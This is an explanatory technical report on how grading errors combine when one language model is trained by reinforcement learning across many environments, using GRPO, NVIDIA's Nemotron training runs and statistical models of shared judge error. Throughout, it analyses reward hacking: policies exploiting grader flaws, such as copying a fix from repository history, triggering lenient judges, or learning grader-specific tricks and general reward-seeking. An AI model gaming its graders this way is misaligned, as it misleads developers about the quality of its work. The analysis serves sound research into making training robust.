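# When many different graders act as one: shared grading errors in AI models trained on many tasks

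## How one model is trained on many tasks with different graders

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring the result and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI companies apply it to large language models after the models have learned to predict text and imitate worked examples. A company typically gathers tasks from many fields, such as mathematics, programming, office work and conversation, and trains one model on all of them. Each kind of task has its own automatic grader, which sometimes gives the wrong score. Researchers disagree about what a model learns when one training run combines many graders with different flaws.

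The model being trained is called the *policy*, a rule that turns a situation into actions or text. An *environment* is a training task with its setting, tools and *grader*, which produces the score. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe typical environments such as a code repository with a bug, where the grader runs the repository's tests. Another is a copy of a holiday-rental website, where the policy has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city and the grader checks its answer.

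### One training step

Take a single mathematics problem. The policy writes sixteen answers to it, which differ because the policy picks its words partly at random. The grader gives 1 to each answer it accepts and 0 to the rest. The training algorithm then compares every score with the average of the group. In a widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), each answer receives an "advantage", which Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, write as

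$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G) + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers in the group, std is the standard deviation of their scores, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

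If the grader accepts four of the sixteen answers, each accepted answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. If it accepts all of them or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore look for tasks that the policy solves some of the time. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent.

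The formula's only information about an answer's quality is its score. If all sixteen answers are wrong and the grader accepts one by mistake, that answer gets an advantage of nearly 4, the largest possible in a group of sixteen. The update then makes the policy more likely to produce that answer, including the feature that misled the grader. A faultless grader would have given all sixteen answers zero, and the policy would not have changed.

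### Graders and their ordinary mistakes

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a key. Its typical mistake is to reject a correct answer. For example, if the key has "1/2" and the policy writes "0.5", a checker that compares strings will mark the answer wrong.

A test suite runs the program the policy has written and checks the output. Tests cover only some of the inputs a program might receive, so a wrong program can pass them all. Limiting the number of tests to save time makes this more likely. NVIDIA did this for the competition-programming tasks in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), with a cap of 50 tests per problem.

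Many tasks have neither an answer key nor tests. For these, a developer can train a reward model, which learns from human preferences to predict which response people would like better. A reward model that compares two responses may favour one because of the order they appear in. NVIDIA's engineers guarded against this by showing their reward model each pair in both orders.

The remaining common grader is a language-model judge, a second model that the developer prompts to assess the response, often against a reference answer or a rubric (a list of criteria). NVIDIA's *LLM-as-Judge* tutorial recommends one when the criterion is hard to express in code, such as whether two sentences mean the same thing. Judges can approve responses that a human marker would reject. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which judges approved a response consisting of a single colon.

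These mistakes have two directions. A *false positive* is a reward for a response that does not deserve it, and a *false negative* is the refusal of a reward to one that does. Write $r^*$ for the score that the designer intended, $\tilde r$ for the score that the grader gives, $\rho^+$ for the rate of false positives among wrong responses and $\rho^-$ for the rate of false negatives among correct ones. If errors depend on nothing except whether the response is correct, then

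$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*$$

With 10 per cent false positives and 20 per cent false negatives, a wrong response earns 0.1 on average and a correct one 0.8. The gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.7, but correct responses still earn more on average, so the policy should still improve, though more slowly. The constant $\rho^+$ drops out when the algorithm subtracts the group average.

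The reassuring result depends on that condition, which fails if a judge approves any response with a certain opening phrase. The judge's error then depends on the response, and the policy can learn the phrase. This is an *exploitable false positive*, a wrong approval that the policy can learn to trigger. Even if it is rare, it can do more damage than a frequent error that the policy can't trigger at will. According to Gupta and Joshi, such errors matter more for training than the overall error rate does.

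*Reward hacking* is getting a high score through a flaw in the grading instead of by doing the intended task. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to it as the most important quality of an environment. In one of their examples, a policy that has to fix a bug finds the fix in the repository's later history. The flaw can be obvious, as in one environment of *Nemotron 3 Nano* where the policy has to summarize a document in a prescribed data format. The grader gives full reward when the format is exactly right and, for simplicity, ignores the content, so a summary full of false statements would earn as much as an accurate one.

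Reward hacking is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. A measure that tracks a goal well tends to track it less well once somebody optimizes for the measure. In reinforcement learning, a grader may be accurate on the responses the policy writes at the start of training, but training then moves the policy towards responses that score high, whether the score comes from quality or from the grader's error.

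### A panel and a mix

A developer can use several graders in two quite different ways, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

In a *panel*, several graders score the same response and the developer combines their scores, for instance by averaging:

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} g_j(y)$$

where $g_j(y)$ is the score that grader $j$ gives to response $y$. If one grader in a panel of five wrongly approves a response and the other four reject it, the combined score is 0.2. The correction happens inside the score, before the policy has learned anything.

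In a *grader mix*, each task has its own grader. A response to a programming task meets the programming tests and no other grader. What training maximizes is a weighted sum over environments,

$$\sum_e w_e\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[g_e(y)\right]$$

where $w_e$ is the share of environment $e$ in the training data and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$. The programming tests cannot outvote a mistaken mathematics checker, because they never run on the mathematics answers. The only thing that the environments have in common is $\theta$. If errors from different graders cancel or reinforce one another in a mix, they do so through their effects on the parameters, and whether that happens depends on how the policy generalizes from one task to another. Evidence about panels therefore does not settle anything about mixes by itself.

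A mix can include graders that are themselves panels. In *Dissecting NeMo Gym* (2026), Lorenzo Xiao of Carnegie Mellon University examined NVIDIA's public library of environments and found several such graders. One of them combines a safety score with a quality score for the same response. A training run that includes this grader is still a mix.

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) trained a single policy on 400 environments, each with its own program to generate problems and another to verify solutions. The tasks included sorting a list, solving a Sudoku and finding an antiderivative, and the system drew an environment at random for each new problem. In controlled comparisons, training on more environments consistently improved results on 50 environments that the policy had never seen. This is good evidence that variety builds general skill, but weaker evidence about flawed grading,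 because the researchers chose tasks that a program can verify reliably.

### The Nemotron 3 Super run

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on an open language model with 120 billion parameters, describes a commercial training mix in unusual detail. The main reinforcement-learning stage trained the policy jointly on 21 environments with 37 datasets. At each step, the system sampled 16 responses to each of 256 prompts, then made a single update from all 4,096 scored responses. Scores for a proof, a refusal and a database query could therefore all affect the same update. Separate stages followed for long software-engineering tasks, which run too slowly to share a batch with the others, and for human preferences.

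Many developers add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, which limits how much it can change to raise a flawed score. NVIDIA's *Multi-Environment RLVR (Stages 1.1–1.3)*, the published recipe for the joint stage, sets this penalty to zero.

NVIDIA's engineers found that joint training gave stable gains, whereas training on a single environment caused severe regressions on other benchmarks. They had seen the same with the smaller *Nemotron 3 Nano*, where the lost performance often could not be recovered. Both reports state the finding in a sentence and give no figures for the single-environment runs. They compare training on all environments at once with training on one alone, but not with training on one field after another. Benchmark scores also don't show whether a policy has learned to exploit a grader. The regressions do show, however, that an update for one environment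 changes behaviour in others, without which the graders in a mix could not interact.

The table shows what did the grading in this run, combining several sources because NVIDIA's report does not list a grader for each of the 21 environments. Many of the environments are reused from *Nemotron 3 Nano*, which describes them, and the recipe lists the judge models with their purposes. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* training guide, several environments also run the policy's output in a sandbox, including one that checks formal proofs in the proof language Lean. For safety and chat, the table matches a judge to an environment by the judge's stated purpose.

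| Environment | What decides the score | Type of grader |
|---|---|---|
| Competition programming | Up to 50 tests per problem | Tests |
| Formal proofs | Lean proof checker | Rule |
| Multiple-choice science | Match with the correct option | Rule |
| Structured output | Exact match with the required format | Rule |
| Office and banking tasks | Final state of a database, compared with the correct state | Rule |
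| Simple writing constraints | Programmed check of each constraint | Rule |
| Free-form science answers | Same meaning as the reference answer | Judge: Qwen3-235B |
| Instructions over several turns | Rubric | Judge: Qwen3-235B |
| Questions on long documents | Assessment of the answer | Judge: Qwen3-235B |
| Safety | Assessment of refusals and of resistance to manipulation | Judge: a 4-billion-parameter safety model |
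| Open-ended chat | Comparison of two responses | Reward model (GenRM) |

Several environments rely on the same judge. Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, decides whether free-form answers match their references and whether the policy followed instructions. NVIDIA's engineers made the reward model, GenRM, by further training another version of Qwen3-235B to reason about two responses, give each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and rank them. In the long-document environment that the later run took over from *Nemotron 3 Nano*, one version of Qwen3-235B wrote the questions and another judged the answers. If the two versions misread a document in the same way, nothing in that environment would catch the error.

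So the 21 environments did not have 21 independently built graders. Rules and tests did much of the grading, and their failures seem unrelated to a language model's blind spots. The language-model judges are the graders that clearly share an origin. They also make up a sizable part of such systems. By Xiao's count, 13 of the 34 graders in NVIDIA's library use a language-model judge.

NVIDIA has kept this design. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a larger joint stage across all available environments, with 8,192 responses per update. According to the model's setup guide, three judge models again serve the whole stage, with Qwen3-235B as the general-purpose judge. NVIDIA then trained several specialist models and had the main policy learn from them. The reasoning specialist trained only on prompts that the equivalence judge had graded, but it taught the main policy in five environments, including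 programming and multiple-choice questions. A quirk of that judge could therefore in principle affect the main policy on tasks that the judge never scored.

### Four views of what the policy learns

One view holds that a varied mix of graders acts like a single flawed grader, because training cancels the errors peculiar to individual graders and amplifies the errors they share. Defenders of variety expect a better outcome, since a trick that earns a high score from one grader fails with most others, while doing the intended task scores well nearly everywhere. A third possibility is that the policy learns to tell the kinds of task apart and forms a separate habit for each, with that grader's particular flaws built in. Or the policy may learn a more general disposition, which researchers call reward-seeking, to work out what the current grader rewards and supply that.

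## The argument that many graders act as one

If a hundred people estimate the length of a table by eye, most of their errors cancel out in the average, but if they all use copies of the same misprinted tape measure, the average is as wrong as the tape. The claim that a varied mix of graders acts like one flawed grader applies this reasoning to training. The averaging argument is strongest for a panel of graders, and extending it to a mix requires extra assumptions.

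### Shared and independent error

Write the score that grader $j$ in a panel gives to response $y$ as

$$g_j(y) = q(y) + b_j + c(y) + u_j(y)$$

Here $q$ is the true quality of the response, and $b_j$ is the grader's general leniency or severity on that prompt. The *shared error* $c$ is the same for every grader, while the *independent error* $u_j$ is specific to grader $j$. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses this decomposition to analyse panels of language-model judges and reward models. Leniency or severity shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt equally, so it can't change which one scores highest, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group average. The shared and independent errors vary from response to response and can change what the policy learns.

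Suppose all the judges in a panel overrate answers that sound confident, and one of them also underrates answers with tables. The first error is part of $c$, and the second is part of that judge's $u_j$.

Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one grader's error $c + u_j$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between two graders' errors. (This $\rho$ is unrelated to the error rates $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$.) If $c$ and the $u_j$ are all uncorrelated with one another, two graders' errors have only $c$ in common, so $\rho$ is the fraction of $\sigma^2$ that comes from $c$. For example, a correlation of 0.1 means that shared error makes up 10 per cent of one grader's error variance.

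Averaging $k$ graders leaves $c$ as it was and divides the variance of the independent part by $k$:

$$\text{Var}(\text{average error}) = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{k} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}$$

A panel of $n$ fully independent graders would have an error variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for $n$ gives the *effective number of graders*:

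$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

As $k$ grows, this approaches $1/\rho$ but never exceeds it. With a correlation of 0.1, a panel of any size is no more accurate than ten independent graders.

The idea is much older than language models. Afrin and Shihab trace the algebra to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on this number tends to be remarkably low. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to language-model judges and found that nine judges amounted to two effective votes.

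The table shows what happens at $\rho = 0.1$ when one grader's error variance is 1.

| Graders | Effective number | Error variance left after averaging | Shared part of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.000 | 10% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 0.190 | 53% |
| 21 | 7.0 | 0.143 | 70% |
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.109 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 0.101 | 99% |

Averaging the grades of 100 graders leaves their shared error the same size but removes almost all of their other errors. The shared error, a minor part of each grader's mistakes, therefore makes up nearly all of the panel's.

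The graders "act as one" in the sense that their average score converges to a single scoring function. Leaving leniency aside, that function is $q(y) + c(y)$, which has a consistent error of its own. The effective number in that row, 9.2, measures accuracy, not convergence. The average is a better grader than any member of the panel, with about a tenth of the error variance, but a hundred more graders of the same kind would not correct its consistent error.

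An error shared by only some graders can dominate the average. Afrin and Shihab's formula uses the average correlation over all pairs of graders, so it still applies when some pairs are closely correlated and others are uncorrelated. Suppose, for illustration, that the errors of the 13 language-model judges in NVIDIA's library correlate at 0.5 with one another, and that the errors of the other 21 graders are uncorrelated with those of any other grader. The average correlation is then only 0.07, and the effective number of graders is about 10. Yet the error common to the 13 judges accounts for three quarters of the error variance that remains after averaging all 34 graders.

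### From a panel to a mix

A mix has no average score in which errors could cancel. What training does average is the effect of a change in the policy. Take a habit that the policy could apply to any task, such as ending every response with a confident statement that it has checked the result. Let $d_e$ be the change in the average score in environment $e$ when the policy adopts the habit. The change in the total that training maximizes is then

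$$\sum_e w_e\, d_e$$

which is a weighted average over environments. Each $d_e$ combines the habit's effect on true quality with the grader's mistaken reaction to it. The part of the reaction that most graders share survives this average, and the parts peculiar to single graders mostly cancel.

The following numbers are invented to show the size of the effect. Scores are measured in standard deviations within a group of responses, roughly the unit GRPO uses. In this example, the graders' mistaken reactions to the habit are normally distributed across tasks, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. On a random task, the habit has a 58 per cent chance of raising the score. Across 400 tasks with separate graders, the standard deviation of the average reaction is $0.5/\sqrt{400} = 0.025$. The mean of 0.1 is four of these standard deviations above zero, so training almost certainly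 pushes the model towards the habit.

Now let the habit do some harm. Graders also respond to true quality, so a loss of quality lowers the score on every task.

| Quality lost through the habit | Chance that one task favours the habit | Chance that 400 tasks together favour it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | over 99.99% |
| 0.04 | 55% | 99% |
| 0.15 | 46% | 2% |

A policy trained on one task would have a 46 per cent chance of picking up the habit that lowers quality by 0.15, and training on the varied mix almost eliminates that risk. The mix also raises the chance of picking up the habit that lowers quality by 0.04 from about even to near certainty. With enough tasks, the outcome depends only on whether the shared reward for a habit exceeds the loss in quality it causes. The argument therefore predicts that variety removes the more harmful habits and leaves less harmful ones that nearly all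 graders slightly overrate, not that variety makes policies worse in general. Several of the remaining habits could still add up to a substantial loss in quality.

By the same calculation, a trick that works on only one grader gains little on average. If it raises the score by 2 on one task and does nothing on the other 399, its average gain is 0.005. If the policy uses the trick on every task, the trick will disappear if its drawbacks lower the average score by more than that.

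In the example, if 0.1 is the typical size of the graders' shared reaction to a habit and 0.5 is the typical spread around it, the correlation between two graders' reactions is $0.01/(0.01+0.25)$, or about 0.04. Four hundred graders then have an effective number of 24. The shared part still makes up 94 per cent of the variance that remains after averaging, so a very weak correlation is enough for the mix to behave like one scoring function.

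How well the errors cancel depends on how many separately built graders there are. If 400 tasks are split equally among four judges, and each judge reacts to the habit in the same way on all its tasks, the standard deviation of the average is 0.25. The mix would then have only a 66 per cent chance of favouring the harmless habit. With 21 separate graders, one for each environment in *Nemotron 3 Super*, the chance would be 82 per cent. Real training mixes may therefore have too few separate graders for independent errors to cancel as well as the argument assumes, and some quirks of individual graders would remain by chance.

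### What selection adds

Averaging determines which errors remain, and optimization then selects for responses on which the remaining error is large and positive. The simplest form of optimization to analyse is best-of-$K$ selection, in which a fixed policy generates $K$ responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

Let $v$ be the variance of the panel's average error, and assume that the error's tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with that variance. Afrin and Shihab prove that the winner's score exceeds its true quality, on average, by at most

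$$\bar b + \sqrt{2v \log K}$$

where $\bar b$ is the panel's average leniency and the logarithm is natural. The proof starts from the fact that the winner's error can't exceed the largest error among the $K$ candidates. Call the errors $z_1, \ldots, z_K$. The exponential of the largest is smaller than the sum of all the exponentials, which gives, for any positive $\lambda$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i z_i\right] \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda z_i}\right] \le \frac{\log K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}$$

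Choosing $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log K / v}$ minimizes the right-hand side and yields the bound. A similar argument shows that, on average, the winner's quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice the square-root term.

With 16 candidates and one grader whose error variance is 1, the square-root term is 2.4. A panel of 100 graders whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 reduces it to 0.8, and 100 independent graders would reduce it to 0.2. Enlarging the correlated panel from 100 graders to 1,000 lowers the term by only another 4 per cent, while raising the number of candidates from 16 to 1,000 increases it by 58 per cent. Past a certain panel size, then, adding graders of the same kind can't offset the effect of searching through more candidates.

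Since $v = \sigma^2/k_{\text{eff}}$, searching $K$ candidates against one grader has the same bound as searching $K^{k_{\text{eff}}}$ candidates against the panel. With the panel of 100, it takes nearly 580 candidates to reach the bound that applies to two candidates under a single grader. This is a good deal of protection, and panels in Afrin and Shihab's own tests overstated quality less than single judges did. But correlation limits the protection, because the exponent $k_{\text{eff}}$ can't exceed $1/\rho$.

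An upper bound on the damage doesn't show that the damage occurs. If the candidates' errors are independent and normal, the largest error grows like $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. But Afrin and Shihab point out that the winner's overstatement and the loss of quality need not grow this way, because the candidate with the largest error may be a poor response that loses anyway.

Reinforcement learning also differs from drawing $K$ candidates from a fixed policy. Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to a search that reacts to earlier scores, but only if the same limits on the errors hold given everything the search has already found. They say this does not fully cover a policy that changes throughout training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) provide a rough comparison in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They measured how far each method moves the policy by its Kullback–Leibler divergence,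 a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-$K$ this is $\log K - (K-1)/K$, which is about 6 for 1,000 candidates and about 10 for 60,000. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further, although Gao and colleagues caution that equal distances don't mean equal amounts of optimization. The bound is best read as showing which error is exposed to a search, not as predicting how much of that error a training run will find.

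### Why disagreement does not reveal shared error

A developer might hope to detect trouble by watching for disagreement within a panel. In the model above, with leniency equal across graders, the expected disagreement is

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{k-1}{k}\,\text{Var}(u_j)$$

where $D$ is the average squared distance between the graders' scores and their mean. The shared error does not appear in this expression. Graders with large independent errors disagree a great deal, yet their average may be accurate. Graders that all make the same mistake agree about it.

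Afrin and Shihab prove that no cleverer analysis of the scores can get round this. Take any function $h(y)$ that averages zero over the responses. Add it to the true quality and subtract it from every grader's error:

$$q'(y) = q(y) + h(y), \qquad c'(y) = c(y) - h(y)$$

We can't tell from a panel's scores alone whether its graders share an error. Suppose all the graders prefer confident answers. They would give the same scores whether confident answers are really better or no better, so every statistic computed from the scores would be the same too. Only evidence from outside the panel, or an additional assumption about the errors, can separate the two cases.

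Comparing the graders with a trusted outside reference, such as human ratings, can misstate how much error they share. If the reference has random errors, those errors enter the comparison with every grader and look like a shared error. With a true correlation of 0.1, grader variance of 1 and reference variance of 0.2, the measured correlation would be 0.25, which would put the ceiling at 4 effective graders instead of 10. A reference that shares the graders' bias hides that bias. Afrin and Shihab propose using two references whose errors are unrelated to each other and to the graders' errors, preferably of different kinds, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

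The difficulty is more basic when a model is trained on a mix of tasks, because training normally records no disagreement between graders. To compare graders, a developer would have to run several of them on the same responses, which is possible only where their tasks overlap.

### When optimization still improves quality

Finding the shared error is compatible with getting better. A policy that maximizes $q + c$ can gain in both. Gao and colleagues work out the simplest case, in which quality and error are independent and both follow normal distributions. Given a score $s$, the expected quality is

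$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \mathbb{E}[q] + (s - \mathbb{E}[s])\,\frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(q)+\text{Var}(\text{error})}$$

Each extra point of score splits between quality and error in proportion to their variances. If quality has variance 1, half of each extra point is quality with a single grader whose error variance is 1, and 90 per cent is quality with the panel of 100. The rest is error, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this effect regressional Goodhart. In this case quality never falls, however hard the optimization. But Gao and colleagues observed quality rising and then falling, and concluded that at least one of the assumptions must fail in practice.

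One candidate is independence. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow quality and error to be correlated while both remain normal. For high scores, expected quality grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\text{Var}(q) + \text{Cov}(q, \text{error})}{\text{Var}(q) + \text{Var}(\text{error}) + 2\,\text{Cov}(q, \text{error})}$$

They assume that quality varies more than error does, which makes the numerator always positive. Without that assumption, it can be negative. For example, if quality has variance 1, error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, quality falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of score. For this to happen, the graders would have to overrate bad responses strongly and consistently. Averaging makes this reversal less likely because it shrinks the error variance.

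Improvement can also stop because quality has a maximum. A correct proof, for example, can't become more correct. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, take quality to be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the error to be exponentially distributed. Past a certain threshold, selecting for still higher scores no longer changes expected quality. If the average error is 0.1, expected quality levels off at 0.90. If the average error is 1, it levels off at 0.58, only slightly above the 0.50 expected from a random choice.

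A post about the paper *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains geometrically why a plateau can turn into a decline. It treats the true reward and the proxy reward as two directions in the space of possible behaviours. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward until the policy reaches a boundary of what is possible. The policy then has to move along the boundary, which still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. In this report's terms, a policy that has exhausted the easy improvements in quality can gain score only through $c$, and may have to give up some quality to do so.

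The third condition concerns rare, extreme errors. An error distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved two results for errors independent of quality. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit as the score threshold rises, because an extreme score most likely comes from high quality and a large error together. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, expected quality falls back to where it started, because an extreme score is more likely to come from one enormous error, which is independent of quality.

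Heavy tails also undermine the first step of the argument. When a sum of independent heavy-tailed errors is extreme, a single error is usually responsible. One grader's error can then dominate a panel's average, so independent errors don't cancel at the extremes. Bounded scores prevent this, since a grader that gives only 0 or 1 can move the average of 100 graders by at most 0.01. In a mix, GRPO's cap on the advantage of any one response also limits the effect of such an error.

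The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have light-tailed errors. They suspect that the decline Gao and colleagues observed came from dependence between quality and error, and they show that a little dependence is enough to cause such a decline. In their example, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the grader is exact on very good and very bad responses but makes normal errors, with variance 4, on those within one standard deviation of average. The grader is unbiased at every level of quality and its errors have light tails. Yet the highest scores go almost entirely to middling responses, so expected quality at those scores falls back to the average.

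Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, extend these results to best-of-$N$ selection with bounded quality. The outcome depends on the kind of error:

| Error in the score | Quality as the number of candidates grows |
|---|---|
| Normal, independent of quality | Rises towards the maximum |
| Laplace (exponential tails), independent of quality | Levels off below the maximum |
| Heavy-tailed, independent of quality | Returns to the average of a random choice |
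| Normal, with the largest variance at one level of quality | Approaches that level, even if it is below average |

The last row seems the most worrying for language-model judges. A bad response may be obviously bad or very persuasive, so a judge's errors could well vary most on bad responses. In one simulation of this kind, selection did harm even though the grader's rank accuracy was 83 per cent. Gui and colleagues found that such failures were rare on real sets of responses and occurred only in code generation.

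For tasks with only right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when selection turns harmful. Suppose that correct answers have the higher mean score, $\mu_c > \mu_w$, but wrong answers have the more variable scores, $\sigma_w > \sigma_c$. With few candidates the difference in means decides the contest, and with many the difference in spread does. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

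$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

If the means differ by 1 and the spreads by 0.5, the reversal happens at about 7 candidates. Halving the difference in spreads raises that number to about 3,000. Averaging over graders narrows the spreads, so the reversal takes far more candidates. If all the spread comes from grading error and $\rho$ is the same for right and wrong answers, the reversal with a panel happens at $n^\star$ raised to the power $k_{\text{eff}}$. Shared error again limits the gain, because $k_{\text{eff}}$ never exceeds $1/\rho$.

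Graders can also act as one in a stricter sense, when developers train them on the same data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model a policy that learns about quality only through $M$ comparisons between responses. They prove that the gain in true quality grows no faster than roughly $\sqrt{\min(\log M, D)}$, where $D$ is the permitted distance from the starting policy. Increasing the comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 raises this limit by only about a tenth. The limit holds however the developer turns the comparisons into a reward model, so fitting fifty reward models to the same comparisons would not raise it.

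### What the argument assumes

Several of the argument's assumptions are matters of degree.

- No environment dominates the training data. If one environment supplies half of it, at least a quarter of a single grader's independent error variance survives, however many other environments there are.
- The policy sometimes shows the habit already. A habit that none of the responses in a group shows gets no push in either direction.
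- Quality and error are separate quantities that add up. A grader that gives only 0 or 1 can underrate a correct answer but never overrate it, which makes its errors depend on quality from the start.
- The errors keep the same pattern as the policy changes. In a comment on the post about *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, John Wentworth objected that this is where such models go wrong. If a score is always within $\epsilon$ of the truth, maximizing it loses at most $2\epsilon$. The serious cases, in his view, are those where the measure stops tracking the goal altogether once behaviour changes. A correlation measured on ordinary responses may therefore reveal little about the unusual responses that training eventually produces.

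The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the policy applies one habit everywhere. In the example with 400 tasks, adopting the harmless habit on all of them raises the average score by 0.10. A policy that could tell the tasks apart, and used the habit only where the grader rewards it, would gain 0.25, making it the better policy by reward alone. Training on the varied mix almost always eliminates the habit that lowers quality by 0.15 as a general habit, but a policy that could tell the tasks apart would still use it on the 46 per cent of tasks where it raises the score. Independent errors would then not cancel at all, because the policy would exploit each of them separately.

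The case for a general habit must rest on how training proceeds. In a simple model, a policy has one adjustable setting for the habit on all tasks and another for each task. All 400 tasks push on the general setting, with an average strength of 0.1, while only one task pushes on each separate setting, with a typical strength of $0.4/400$, or 0.001. The general habit therefore starts growing about a hundred times faster, and the separate ones catch up only if training continues long enough. A real network's settings aren't divided this neatly, and how readily it separates tasks depends on how differently it represents them and how much training it gets on each.

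## The argument that variety protects the intended task

If general habits grow fastest when they raise scores on most tasks, then the habit of doing the task properly should grow fastest of all, because every grader in a mix rewards it, whatever else that grader rewards by mistake. Defenders of variety can therefore accept that training averages over graders. They argue that averaging preserves true quality $q$ as well as the shared error $c$, and that $q$ usually has a much larger effect on scores.

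### Quality against shared error

Suppose every grader in a mix has a false positive rate of 10 per cent and a false negative rate of 20 per cent, and the policy is right 60 per cent of the time. A habit of checking each step corrects a quarter of the policy's wrong responses, which raises the average score by 0.07. Confident wording raises every grader's false positive rate from 10 to 15 per cent, which adds only 0.02. If confident wording also lowers the policy's accuracy, a drop of about 3 percentage points cancels this gain.

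The gains from training on 400 environments and from NVIDIA's joint training suggest that useful general habits exist and that models learn them during training.

But the two habits in the example don't compete, because a policy can check its steps and also sound confident, and so earn both rewards. Fast growth in quality doesn't remove a shared flaw unless the flaw interferes with quality.

The comparison also changes if the flaw is reliable. Correcting a wrong response raises its expected score from 0.1 to 0.8, while a trick that always secures approval raises it to 1. The trick therefore scores higher than doing the task, and it may be much easier to learn.

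What counts as quality also differs more across tasks than the symbol $q$ suggests. Sorting a list and refusing a dangerous request both benefit from careful reading, but most of the skill each requires doesn't help with the other. Only the common part is reinforced in every environment, so it is the part to compare with the shared error.

### Random errors and Youden's J

Defenders of variety also argue that most grading errors do little lasting harm. The factor $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$, by which errors shrink the score gap between correct and wrong responses, is known as Youden's $J$:

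$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = 1-\rho^- - \rho^+$$

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct responses that the grader accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses it accepts. A perfect grader has $J = 1$, and a grader that accepts responses at random has $J = 0$. If $J$ is negative, the grader is more likely to accept a wrong response than a correct one.

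Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for GRPO. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a given problem wrongly, and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the scores. Correct responses then have an average advantage $J/\sigma(p)$ higher than wrong ones, and in the simplest case $p$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

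where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right except $J$ and the minus sign is positive. So if $J$ is above zero, the policy improves until it makes no mistakes, however noisy the grader. Noise changes the rate of learning but not where it ends. By their estimate, training with $J = 0.5$ takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect grader.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems while flipping the test results at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8 per cent of the validation problems.

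| $J$ | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted. The runs stopped after two passes through the data, so they don't show whether the noisy ones would eventually have caught up.

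The two runs with $J = 0.3$ differ because of $\sigma(p)$. If every problem started at a 12.8 per cent success rate, the initial speed of learning under the formula would be about half the noise-free speed with false negatives alone, and less than a quarter of it with false positives alone. When a grader approves 70 per cent of wrong responses, the few correct responses hardly stand out from the rest of their group.

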